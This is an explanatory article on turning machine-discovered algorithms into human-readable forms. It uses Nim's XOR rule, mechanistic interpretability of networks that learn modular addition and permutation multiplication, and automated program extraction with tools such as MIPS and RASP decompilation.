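# Translating machine-discovered algorithms into forms people can learn from

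## What does it mean to translate a machine-discovered algorithm?

A machine-discovered algorithm is a procedure that a computer found through training or automated search, without a person designing it step by step. Such procedures now play chess and Go better than any human, predict the shapes of proteins, and fit formulas to experimental data. The people who run them often cannot explain how they work. Translating one means restating it in a form a person can follow, such as a set of rules, a formula, a short program, or a lesson.

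It is harder than it looks to tell whether a restatement has succeeded, because a short formula can still confuse readers and a clear set of rules can misdescribe what the machine does.

### Networks, training and policies

Most machine-discovered algorithms are contained in neural networks, which are very long formulas built from simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to later neurons. The weights hold what the network has learned, so two networks with the same layout but different weights can do entirely different jobs.

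Training sets the network's weights. A program typically starts them at random, runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps, often millions of times. The resulting procedure counts as machine-discovered because nobody picks the individual weights, even though people wrote the training program.

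Reinforcement learning trains a system with rewards instead of correct answers. The system acts, receives a reward (say +1 for winning a game and −1 for losing it), and adjusts so that actions that led to reward become more likely. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, often stored in a neural network.

One example is the program in *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022). It is modelled on AlphaZero, a system that reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself, and it was trained on Nim, a game in which two players take counters from heaps. The network's input is a string with a one for each counter still on the board and a zero for each counter removed. Its outputs are a probability for every possible move (the policy) and a number between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win (the value). A search procedure uses both to look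 ahead before each move. After each game, the program labels the positions of a won game +1 and those of a lost game −1. It trains the value estimate on these labels and the policy on the moves that the search favoured. The labels are unreliable early in training because a bad position also gets +1 if the opponent blundered.

### Weights, code and bare solutions

How much work a translator faces depends on the form in which the discovery arrives.

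A machine-discovered algorithm may arrive as the weights of a neural network. Anyone with the file can run the complete procedure, but nothing in the file is labelled. The best-known case in science is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence and has a public database of predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) counts it among systems that often predict accurately without the explicit symbolic theories that science has traditionally favoured. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a trained network's internal computations, with the aim of stating what algorithm they carry out. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) repeats the researcher Chris Olah's comparison of this work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, which contains all the instructions but none of the programmer's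 variable names or comments. The goal, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), is a description potentially as explicit as pseudocode, the half-English notation programmers use to sketch algorithms for one another. Bereska and Gavves also warn that the units a network computes with need not match human concepts. A translator would then have to find words for units that have no existing names.

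A discovery can also arrive already written in symbols, as code or a formula. BACON, a program from the 1980s, searched tables of measurements for ratios, products and differences that stayed constant, and built equations from them. King notes that BACON could rediscover the forms of well-known scientific laws, and that researchers would now call its task symbolic regression, which means searching for a short mathematical expression that fits the data. Newer searches write whole programs, such as ones for packing items into as few bins as possible. Someone translating a formula starts much further along than someone translating a file of weights, but the formula comes without an explanation of why it works.

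The third possibility is a bare solution, which gives the answers without any procedure for producing them. The standard example is a table that lists the best move in every position of a game. Chess programs use such tables for endings with few pieces left. The translator has to invent a procedure that would generate the table.

These forms are partly interchangeable. A network can be turned into a table by running it on every possible input, if there are few enough inputs. Zhou and Riis's smallest Nim board, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, has 3,840 positions, which makes a manageable table. Adding heaps of 11 and 13 raises the number to 645,120.

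### A worked example

Nim also shows what a complete translation looks like. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With three heaps of 0 to 7 counters, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 positions. If a computer worked backwards from the empty board and printed a table marking each position as won or lost for the player about to move, one rule could replace the whole table.

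This example is only an illustration, because people solved the game by hand. Bouton published the solution in *Nim, A Game with a Complete Mathematical Theory* (1901), long before computers existed.

The rule uses binary numbers and an operation called XOR ("exclusive or", written ⊕). Write each heap size in binary, one under the other. In each column, put down 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. The player to move loses exactly when every column gives 0 (assuming that the opponent then plays correctly). For heaps of 3, 5 and 6:

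| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the player who has to move at 3, 5, 6 is in a losing position. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary, and their XOR is 010, or 2. Because the XOR isn't zero, the player to move can win. To find the winning move, the player XORs each heap with 2 and looks for a result smaller than the heap: 3 ⊕ 2 = 1, 4 ⊕ 2 = 6, 5 ⊕ 2 = 7. Only the heap of 3 gets smaller, so the one winning move is to take two counters from it, which leaves 1, 4 and 5, whose XOR is zero.

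The rule works for two reasons. If the XOR is zero, any move makes it nonzero, because a move changes exactly one heap and so flips at least one column from even to odd. If the XOR is not zero, the player can always make it zero by finding the leftmost column where the XOR has a 1, choosing a heap with a 1 in that column, and replacing that heap with its XOR with the total. This changes the heap's digit in that column from 1 to 0 and leaves the digits to the left unchanged, so the new heap is smaller and the move is legal. A player who leaves an XOR of zero once can therefore do so on every later turn. The empty board also has an XOR of zero, so only that player can reach it, leaving the opponent with no move.

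### Readable, understandable, teachable

A programmer could write the rule for a lost position as `a ^ b ^ c == 0`. That line is readable in the sense that a person can parse its symbols, whether or not they see why the procedure works. Many programmers could evaluate it correctly for any three heaps without knowing what it has to do with winning.

A procedure is understandable if a person can grasp it well enough to predict what it does and adapt it to new cases. Adding a fourth heap is an easy case, since the two facts above don't depend on the number of heaps. Limiting how many counters a player may take is harder. If nobody may take more than two at a time, the correct rule replaces each heap by its remainder on division by 3 before taking the XOR. With heaps of 3, 5 and 6, the remainders are 0, 2 and 0, their XOR is 2, and the player to move now wins by taking two counters from the heap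 of 5. Someone who had only memorised the one-line program would still call the position lost, while someone who knew why zero was safe would at least notice that the argument no longer holds, because the winning reply may now be an illegal move.

A procedure is teachable if people who lack it can learn it from the restatement in a reasonable time and then do the task better. This depends on the learner and the presentation as much as on the rule. In Nim, few people can XOR the heap sizes in binary in their heads, but many more can split each heap into fours, twos and ones and cancel equal pairs. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6 split into 2 + 1, 4 + 1 and 4 + 2, so everything cancels and the position is lost for the player to move. This is the same algorithm, but very likely a better lesson. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) describes a "cognitive window", a conjecture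 that a machine-learned theory does harm when learning it requires searching through more candidate ideas than working memory can manage.

### Fidelity

A translation's fidelity is how often it gives the same output as the original system. The XOR rule agrees with the printed table on all 512 positions, so its fidelity is 100 per cent.

A faithful translation of a system that makes mistakes has to reproduce those mistakes, so fidelity is different from correctness, though the two are easy to confuse. Zhou and Riis checked their value network for Nim against the true answers, which the XOR rule supplies. With five heaps the network judged 90 per cent of positions correctly by the end of training, with six a little over 60 per cent, and with seven about 50 per cent, which they liken to random guessing. These figures measure the network's accuracy, but they would also measure the XOR rule's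 fidelity if someone offered it as a translation of what the network computes. The rule is always correct about Nim, but it would be a very bad translation of the seven-heap network.

A rule can also have high fidelity without distinguishing between positions. In the table of 512 positions, the player to move loses in only 64, so the "rule" that the player to move always wins matches 448 rows, or 87.5 per cent. The 90 per cent for five heaps may be just as uninformative. By the XOR rule, 384 of the 3,840 positions on that board are lost, so a program that called every position won would also score exactly 90 per cent. The network's choice of moves is better evidence that it had learned something, because on five heaps its top-ranked move was correct clearly more often than a random choice would be. On seven heaps that advantage had almost disappeared.

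Testing a translation's fidelity also requires choosing which inputs to compare. Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which wins from the standard starting position, from an expert, which finds the best move in any position that legal play can reach. They imagine a board with one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by removing the heap of two, after which each turn can only remove a single counter. The rule "Take the whole big heap" would match such a champion in every game the champion starts. But if the heap of two is next to 57 single counters, the winning move is to take one counter from it. A fidelity score computed only from the champion's own games would not show that the rule fails there, so a fidelity figure means little unless the reader knows which cases were tested.

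### Michie's three criteria

The British computer scientist Donald Michie tried to include human understanding in the definition of machine learning. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) report that he judged learning systems separately on how well they predict and how comprehensible their hypotheses are, and that in 1988 he set out three increasingly strict criteria. Later definitions mostly kept predictive accuracy and dropped comprehensibility, which Muggleton and colleagues explain by the fact that only accuracy was easy to measure.

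A system meets the weak criterion if it predicts better as it receives more data. One can test this by training the system on increasing amounts of data and scoring it on cases it has not seen. The criterion does not require anyone to understand what the system has learned. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, says that most modern machine learning systems have reached only this level, and counts AlphaGo, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, among them.

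To meet the strong criterion, a system must also state its hypothesis in symbols. Testing this means checking that the output contains a rule, formula or program that people can read and that makes the predictions. BACON's equations qualify, but a file of weights does not. The criterion ensures little beyond readability. As Muggleton and colleagues report it, it puts no limit on length, so on a literal reading the table of 512 Nim positions might also pass.

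The ultra-strong criterion brings in people. The system must teach its hypothesis to a human, who then performs better than a human who studied the training data alone. Muggleton and colleagues turned this into something one can measure, on the model of the reading tests that schoolchildren sit. They define the comprehensibility of a program as the average accuracy with which people, after a brief study of it "and without further sight", classify new cases drawn at random from its domain. Write *E* for a set of training examples, *M(E)* for the program that a learning system *M* derives from them, and *C(S, ·)* for the average score of people from a population *S* after studying whatever stands in the second place. The ultra-strong criterion then demands

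*C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E)*.

For Nim, the experimenter would show one group some positions marked won or lost, show a comparable group the XOR rule, and test both on new positions. About half of the new positions would have to be lost, or a participant who always answered "won" would score well without having learned anything.

*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) interprets the criterion as requiring a presentation that is "communicatively effective" and raises "joint performance", which seems to describe a person working with the machine's hypothesis still at hand. Under Muggleton and colleagues' definition, the person is tested without the hypothesis, so they must have learned something they can use alone. This requirement is more demanding and closer to teaching. It still doesn't show that the person understands a procedure well enough to adapt it, because the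 test cases come from the same domain as the rule. A participant could get full marks by XORing heaps and still be lost if the number of counters per turn were capped.

The definition does rule out relying on people's own reports of how well they understand. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) points out that these reports may be biased by how well people know the subject, and it too scores how well they predict. Direct tests matter because a readable rule can leave people worse off. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, 2020) found that some machine-learned theories of simple two-person games helped people to play, while others led to significantly worse performance than learning without help.

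## How do researchers read an algorithm out of a network's weights by hand?

Suppose a network has learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after division by 113. One translation is the line of code `(a + b) % 113`, which matches a well-trained network on practically every input but doesn't show how the network gets its answers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability want a description that also matches the steps inside the network. They often practise on small tasks like this one because they know every right answer in advance and can run the network on every possible input.

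*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known analysis of this kind. It studies a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The input is two numbers from 0 to 112 followed by an equals sign. The network receives each number as one of 113 unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 5 comes after 4. It replaces each symbol with a list of 128 learned values, called an embedding. An attention layer then combines information about both numbers at the equals sign, a layer of 512 neurons processes the result, and an output step gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit. The network outputs the answer with the highest score.

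There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and the researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of them. It soon got all the training sums right while doing badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. Memorised answers can't explain success on unseen sums, so by then the weights had to contain some general method.

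### From waves to a method

An early clue came when co-author Tom Lieberum noticed that the network's internal values were surprisingly periodic. A single embedding value, read off for each number from 0 to 112, follows a mixture of a few regular waves. A Fourier transform splits such a sequence into waves and measures the strength of each. With 113 numbers there are 56 possible frequencies, where the frequency is the number of full waves that fit into the sequence. Only six had any real strength in the embedding, and the later layers made significant use of only five: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

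A cosine wave and a sine wave of the same frequency give a position on a circle. At frequency *k*, the number *a* is at the angle 2π*ka*/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. Full turns don't change the position, so sums with the same remainder after division by 113 end up at the same point. People do the same when they work out that eight hours after 9 o'clock is 5 o'clock.

The network has cosines and sines to work with, not angles, so it can't simply add them. Nanda, who did the reverse-engineering, found that it uses two identities from school trigonometry:

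cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

Here *x* and *y* are the angles for the two inputs. The attention layer and the neurons carry out the multiplications. For each candidate answer *c*, with angle *z*, the output step then computes

cos(*x* + *y* − *z*) = cos(*x* + *y*) cos *z* + sin(*x* + *y*) sin *z*.

This last step is only a weighted sum, because cos *z* and sin *z* are fixed numbers stored in the weights. The result is 1 when *c* is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The network does this at each of its five frequencies and adds the results.

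The arithmetic is easier to follow with a modulus of 7. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 5, whose sum, 8, leaves a remainder of 1. At frequency 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, or about 51.4 degrees, so 3 has cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, while 5 has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The cosine identity gives (−0.901)(−0.223) − (0.434)(−0.975) = 0.62, and the sine identity gives 0.78. Those are the cosine and sine of 51.4 degrees, the position of 1.

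With a modulus of 7 there are only three distinct frequencies. The table shows cos(2π*k*(3 + 5 − *c*)/7) for each of them:

| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
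| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

The right answer scores 3 and every wrong one scores −0.5. For a wrong answer, the terms for *k* = 0 to 6 are the horizontal positions of seven points spaced evenly around a circle, so they add up to zero. The *k* = 0 term is 1, so the other six add up to −1. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 repeat the values of 3, 2 and 1, so the terms for 1, 2 and 3 add up to half of that, or −0.5.

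The real network uses five frequencies out of 56, so its wrong answers don't all get the same score. It needs more than one because at any single frequency, some wrong answer falls right next to the correct one on the circle and scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer, so a little noise could cause an error. With all five weighted equally, the right answer scores 5, and the numbers just above and below it score about −2.

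### Breaking the network to test the account

The weights fit this account closely. The connections from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder is less than 0.55 per cent of the total size. Nanda and colleagues measured the signal that feeds the cosine pattern at frequency 14 and got roughly 44.6 cos *x* cos *y* − 43.6 sin *x* sin *y*. The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal in size, and they nearly are. Over all possible sums and answers, the five cosines account for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores.

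But a good fit doesn't prove that the network relies on these patterns. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka separate methods that only observe a network from methods that intervene in it. A common intervention is ablation, in which the researcher removes or replaces part of the computation and measures how much worse the network performs. Nanda and colleagues measured the damage with the loss, a number that falls as the network puts more probability on the right answers. The loss was 0.00000024 before any ablation, and it would be about 4.7 if the network gave all 113 answers the same probability.

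When the researchers removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, the loss rose significantly. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70 per cent. Similarly, keeping only the ten patterns in the layer of neurons halved the loss, while deleting just those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing. The researchers also replaced the activity of 433 neurons with short formulas in sines and cosines, and the network's accuracy did not change. Since the loss fell in several of these tests, the parts of the network that the account leaves out were probably making its predictions worse.

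The account also helped to explain the delayed jump, which nobody could have worked out from the formula `(a + b) % 113` alone. Nanda and colleagues measured how well the network did at each stage of training with only the five frequencies, and how well it did on its training sums without them. For roughly the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised. From then until about pass 9,400, it built up the circular method, although its performance on unseen sums hardly changed. The jump came after that, as weight decay, which keeps pushing every weight towards zero during training, removed the memorised answers.

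### Clocks and pizzas

Networks trained on this task don't all use the same method, so one careful analysis isn't enough. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed this with small transformers trained to add modulo 59. The method that Nanda and colleagues described, which the paper calls the clock, has to multiply values from one input by values from the other, which an attention layer can do. In one version of the network, Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the inputs, leaving the computation to ordinary neurons. This network also reached perfect accuracy and arranged the numbers on circles, but it combined them differently.

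Its method, called the pizza, starts from the midpoint between the two inputs. With seven numbers around a circle, the midpoint of 3 and 5 lies on the line through the centre and 4. The midpoints of 0 and 1 and of 2 and 6 lie on the same line, on the far side of the centre. All of these pairs add up to 1 modulo 7, and each of the other six answers has its own line. The network can get the answer by finding the line nearest the midpoint, as if the circle were cut into thin pizza slices. Treating opposite slices alike requires an absolute value instead of a multiplication, and ordinary neurons produce absolute values easily.

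The pizza works badly when the two inputs lie nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines cross. This shows up in the scores. If *w* is the size of one step around the circle, the two methods give an answer *c* these scores:

clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as the inputs approach opposite sides of a circle. Networks make up for this by using several circles with different frequencies, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network only one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent when it had three.

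They also tested both formulas against the pizza network's scores when it was limited to one circle. The pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation and the clock formula about 75 per cent. A researcher who had never thought of the pizza formula could easily have taken the clock formula's 75 per cent for a decent fit with some noise, and published the wrong algorithm.

The attention layer seems to determine which method a network learns. When Zhong and colleagues changed the attention from fixed to normal in small steps, the networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, at a point that depended on the network's width. Some networks near the switch may use both. But by Zhong and colleagues' strict test for circles, only about 34 per cent of their one-layer transformers placed the numbers on circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. In other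 networks they saw lines and three-dimensional curves, which they left for later study. Most of the networks they trained therefore don't clearly fit either method.

Later papers have looked for what the variants have in common. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that one abstract algorithm underlies them. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model, a type of image generator, that had learned to add numbers given as pictures. One abstract description may well fit both clock and pizza, since both turn numbers into angles. But it would have to leave out the step where they differ, and predicting which sums a damaged network gets wrong would require knowing that step.

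### Two readings of the same network

The clock and the pizza are different methods used by different networks. A dispute over permutations raised a harder problem, because it concerned networks of the same design, trained in the same way on the same task.

A permutation is a way of rearranging objects. Five objects have 120 permutations, and carrying out one after another gives another permutation, so the full multiplication table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. The network receives two permutations and has to name the result. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which reuses this task, trains on 40 per cent of the table and keeps the other 8,640 entries for testing. The test entries are new combinations of permutations that appear in training, so a network can get them right only by learning the rule for combining permutations.

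*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained such networks by generalising the clock. Mathematicians can assign each permutation a matrix, a square grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. Then, for every candidate *c*, it multiplies the product by the matrix that undoes *c* and scores the candidate by the trace of the result, the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. If *c* is right, the matrices cancel to leave the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. A rotation by an angle θ also has a matrix, with trace 2 cos θ, so the clock is a special case.

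The researchers used the same kind of evidence as before. Two sets of matrices explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores. The researchers could recover the product matrices from the neurons almost exactly, and removing the products for the more important set raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, apart from single numbers that record whether a permutation is even or odd. They argue that neurons instead determine which of several sets of permutations, called cosets, could contain the result.

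A pack of five cards illustrates their main example. Someone shuffles the cards twice, and we want to know whether the card in place 5 ends up in place 1. It does exactly when the first shuffle moves it to the place from which the second shuffle fills place 1. A neuron can test this by giving places 1 to 5 the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for the second shuffle and the same numbers with opposite signs for the first. If the places match, their two numbers add up to zero. If the card went to place 2 but place 1 gets its card from place 3, the sum is −2 + 0 = −2.

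The neurons in this network use a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When the sum is −2, the neuron therefore outputs zero even though the places differ, so the network also needs neurons with the signs reversed. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of places, and together their answers identify any permutation of five objects.

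Stander and colleagues tested some odd predictions of this account on 128 networks. Reversing the signs of both contributions should do no harm, because a sum of zero stays zero, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Reversing only one should stop them from cancelling, and accuracy fell to 0 per cent. Replacing ReLU with an absolute value should help, because each neuron could then detect a mismatch in either direction. The loss did fall, and Stander and colleagues point out that the matrix account gives no reason to expect this.

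The trace explains much of why Chughtai and colleagues found such good evidence for matrices. If you write a permutation as a grid of zeros and ones, its trace is the number of objects that stay in place. When the grid stands for the right answer followed by undoing *c*, the trace is the number of objects on which *c* and the right answer agree. A network that checks the objects one at a time and counts the matches would produce the same pattern of scores without multiplying any matrices. Stander and colleagues prove a version of this for the cosets they observed, and conclude that most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. They could not reproduce the evidence for the multiplication itself.

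Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argue that both teams overlooked part of the structure. In their account, the matrices matter because they shuffle a fixed set of vectors. In the main example, these vectors are five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space. Each neuron handles a pair of these arrows, and five arrows make 25 pairs, matching the 25 questions about places. The numbers a neuron gives to the five places are then the positions of the five arrows along a single line.

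Wu and colleagues also set a stricter test for explanations. Running all 14,400 inputs gives a network's accuracy, but a program that uses a correct explanation should be able to prove a minimum accuracy with less computation. Proofs based on their own explanation were three times as fast as running every input, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks. They could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone, which is a good reason to prefer theirs. Where the guarantee fell below 95 per cent, the proof method may be too crude, or the explanation may still be missing something.

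All this took a lot of work for networks with a single hidden layer. Nanda and colleagues mention "significant amounts of manual effort" and think that larger models will need automated methods. Stander and colleagues began by "staring at the weights and activations". Once they suspected that cosets were involved, they could have a computer compare every neuron with all 156 subgroups of the permutations of five objects. Mathematicians had already catalogued those subgroups, but there would be no such catalogue for a procedure that is new to people. Even with the catalogue, Stander and colleagues needed "extensive effort" to understand why they disagreed with Chughtai and colleagues.

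### Comparing networks without reading them

Researchers could save some of this labour if they knew, before interpreting two networks, that both used the same method. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require anyone to state the method. They make variants of a network by altering parts that don't affect how it does the task, so the variants should still use the same method. Then they compare internal activations. If two networks share a method, a variant of one should be as likely to resemble the other network as the one it came from. Their score, congruity, is 1 when similarity doesn't help identify which network a variant came from and 0 when it always identifies the right one.

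To check the congruity score against known answers, Sun and Toneva wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count. They built each algorithm into a transformer and generated 100 variants of it. Variants of the same algorithm had high congruity with one another. The sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting algorithms, so the score also seems to reflect partial similarity.

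Sun and Toneva then tested language models on a task in which the model reads that John and Mary went to a store and that John gave a drink to someone, and has to supply "Mary". Other researchers had already traced the parts of GPT-2 and Pythia models that do this, and found that the two families do it differently. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters matched one with 2.8 billion, so Sun and Toneva suggest that interpreting the small one would be enough for this task.

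Two of the smaller Pythia models also resembled GPT-2 models more than expected, and Sun and Toneva could only guess at the reason. Their test also requires knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant, which for these language models came from earlier analyses. The test can't correct a wrong translation either, because if those analyses had attributed the same wrong algorithm to every Pythia model, the models would still have matched one another.

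## Can a program be extracted from a network automatically?

Because reading weights by hand is slow, several research groups have tried to write software that takes in a trained network and returns a program. They have succeeded with many small networks trained on simple tasks. When extraction fails, though, it is hard to tell whether the network contains no short program or the method missed it.

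### MIPS: from a recurrent network to Python

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, built MIPS, an early system that works on recurrent neural networks. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and stores information from earlier items as a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each step, one function computes the new hidden state from the old one and the next item, and a second function computes the output from the new hidden state.

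MIPS trains networks of various sizes on a task and keeps the smallest it can find that gets every test case right. Many different sets of weights produce exactly the same behaviour, so MIPS then tidies the weights by looking for an equivalent set with more zeros and whole numbers. For the task of adding up the last five numbers in a list, the program extracted without tidying was full of constants such as 190, 472 and 480. After tidying, the program simply stored the last five numbers and added them.

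The next step replaces the hidden state with discrete values. In a network that had learned to add binary numbers, about 10,000 recorded hidden states fell into four tight clusters. Four clusters can represent two bits, so MIPS tries every way of assigning the bits and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. Other networks store whole numbers. If the clusters lie at 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap between them is a multiple of 1.5, so MIPS can relabel them 1, 2, 4 and 5.

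The network is now a finite state machine, a table that lists the next state for every combination of state and input. MIPS uses symbolic regression to find a short formula for the table and puts the formula into a Python loop. For binary addition, the loop contains these two lines:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

Here `c` and `d` are the two digits in the current column, `b` is the digit carried from the previous column, and `a` is the digit to write down. The program does ordinary column addition with carrying. Michaud and colleagues also used a verification tool to prove that it adds binary numbers of any length correctly, which testing alone could not have shown.

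MIPS was tested on 62 tasks, excluding those that the networks had failed to learn. It produced a fully correct program for 32. GPT-4 Turbo, which received example lists and had three attempts at each task, solved 30 and missed 13 of the ones that MIPS solved. The comparison doesn't apply to current language models, which superseded GPT-4 Turbo long ago. It was rough even then, because GPT-4 Turbo could write a program to sum the last four numbers but not one to sum the last two.

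Some failures came from hidden states that were too noisy to relabel correctly. Others came from networks that didn't use discrete states. When the task was to output the most common number so far, the networks stored a continuous quantity, which MIPS could not express.

### A programming language for transformers

Transformers need a different approach because they have no running state to turn into a table and instead compare positions in the input through attention. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations imitate what a transformer does. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns a RASP program into a working transformer, so that researchers could test interpretability methods on networks with a known algorithm. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, did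 the reverse and extracted programs from transformers they had trained in the normal way.

Their dialect, D-RASP, starts with two variables for each position, one for the symbol there and one for the position itself. Each variable is a list with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. Programs build new variables from these with a few operations.

`select` gives a score to a pair of positions. For a position *i* and a position *s* at or before it, the score is

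score(*i*, *s*) = *q*(*i*)ᵀ *A* *k*(*s*),

where *q* and *k* are variables and *A* is a table of numbers. If both variables record symbols, the formula just looks up one entry of *A*, in the row for the symbol at *i* and the column for the symbol at *s*.

`aggregate` turns these scores into weights and takes a weighted average over the positions:

weight(*i*, *s*) = exp(score(*i*, *s*)) / Σ exp(score(*i*, *s*′)), with the sum over all *s*′ up to *i*.

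If one score is far above the rest, the average is almost a copy of the value at that position. If all the scores are equal, it is a plain average of all the values so far.

An element-wise operation applies a function at each position separately. Finally, `project` converts variables into a score for every possible next symbol.

### Rewriting the network and cutting it down

Huang and colleagues first rewrite the entire transformer as a D-RASP program. The network initially represents each position as the sum of one part for its symbol and one for its place in the string. Attention multiplies two such sums, and the product expands into four terms, just as (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*) does. Each term becomes a `select` with its own table, whose rows and columns stand for symbols or positions. The tables don't include the unlabelled numbers that the network uses at each position, of which there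 may be 256.

The rewriting is exact under one assumption about layer normalisation, a step inside a transformer that divides each list of numbers by its own spread. Because the divisor depends on the whole list, the sum no longer separates neatly into parts. Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the divisor with almost no effect on the output. They learn the constants during extraction and check whether the network still behaves as before. If it doesn't, the method fails at this point.

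Even when the assumption holds, the program soon becomes too long for anyone to read as layers are added. A transformer with one layer and one attention head translates into a program of 13 lines. In a network with four layers of four heads, the number of variables grows with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and then 20,000. The last layer has to compare every pair of 2,000 variables in each of its four heads, which takes 16 million lines.

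The second stage therefore uses automated ablation to remove everything the network doesn't need. Each connection gets a gate, and a training run closes as many gates as it can while keeping the output close to the original. A closed gate replaces the signal with a fixed value, so the connection carries no information about the input. The software never writes out all 16 million lines, because it prunes whole components before splitting the remaining ones into finer pieces.

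The surviving lines still contain tables and functions made of learned numbers. Where possible, the software replaces them with primitives from a library that the researchers wrote. One primitive table matches identical symbols, another picks out the previous position, and a primitive function keeps only the largest entry of a list. In the published programs, primitives replaced 34 per cent of the `select` operations, 30 per cent of the `project` operations and 19 per cent of the element-wise ones. A person has to interpret the rest from heat maps, so the method is not fully automatic.

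An extraction counts as successful if, on at least 90 per cent of test inputs, the program's response matches the network's at every position that counted in training. Huang and colleagues say they chose this threshold by common sense. It applies to the pruned program, and adding primitives can push the readable version below it. One program for counting fell from 94 to 86 per cent, and one for taking three majority votes at once fell from 92 to 80, but the average across all the programs was 95 per cent.

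### Two extracted programs

In one task, the network reads a string of letters and has to name the most frequent one. Huang and colleagues trained a one-layer and a four-layer network on it, and their full rewritings had 56 and 16,201,616 lines. Pruning cut both to three lines. Leaving out some details about special markers, the three lines are:

```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1 = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
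prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

Suppose the input is "banana", with one marker at the start and another at the end. The first line has no selector, so it takes a plain average over all eight positions, giving *a* a share of 3/8, *n* 2/8, *b* 1/8 and each marker 1/8. The second line uses each letter's share as its score and ignores the markers. The third turns the scores into probabilities, and *a* gets the highest. The program for the four-layer network agreed with that network on almost every test input. Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks with the one-layer design from different random starting weights, and all ten gave the same program.

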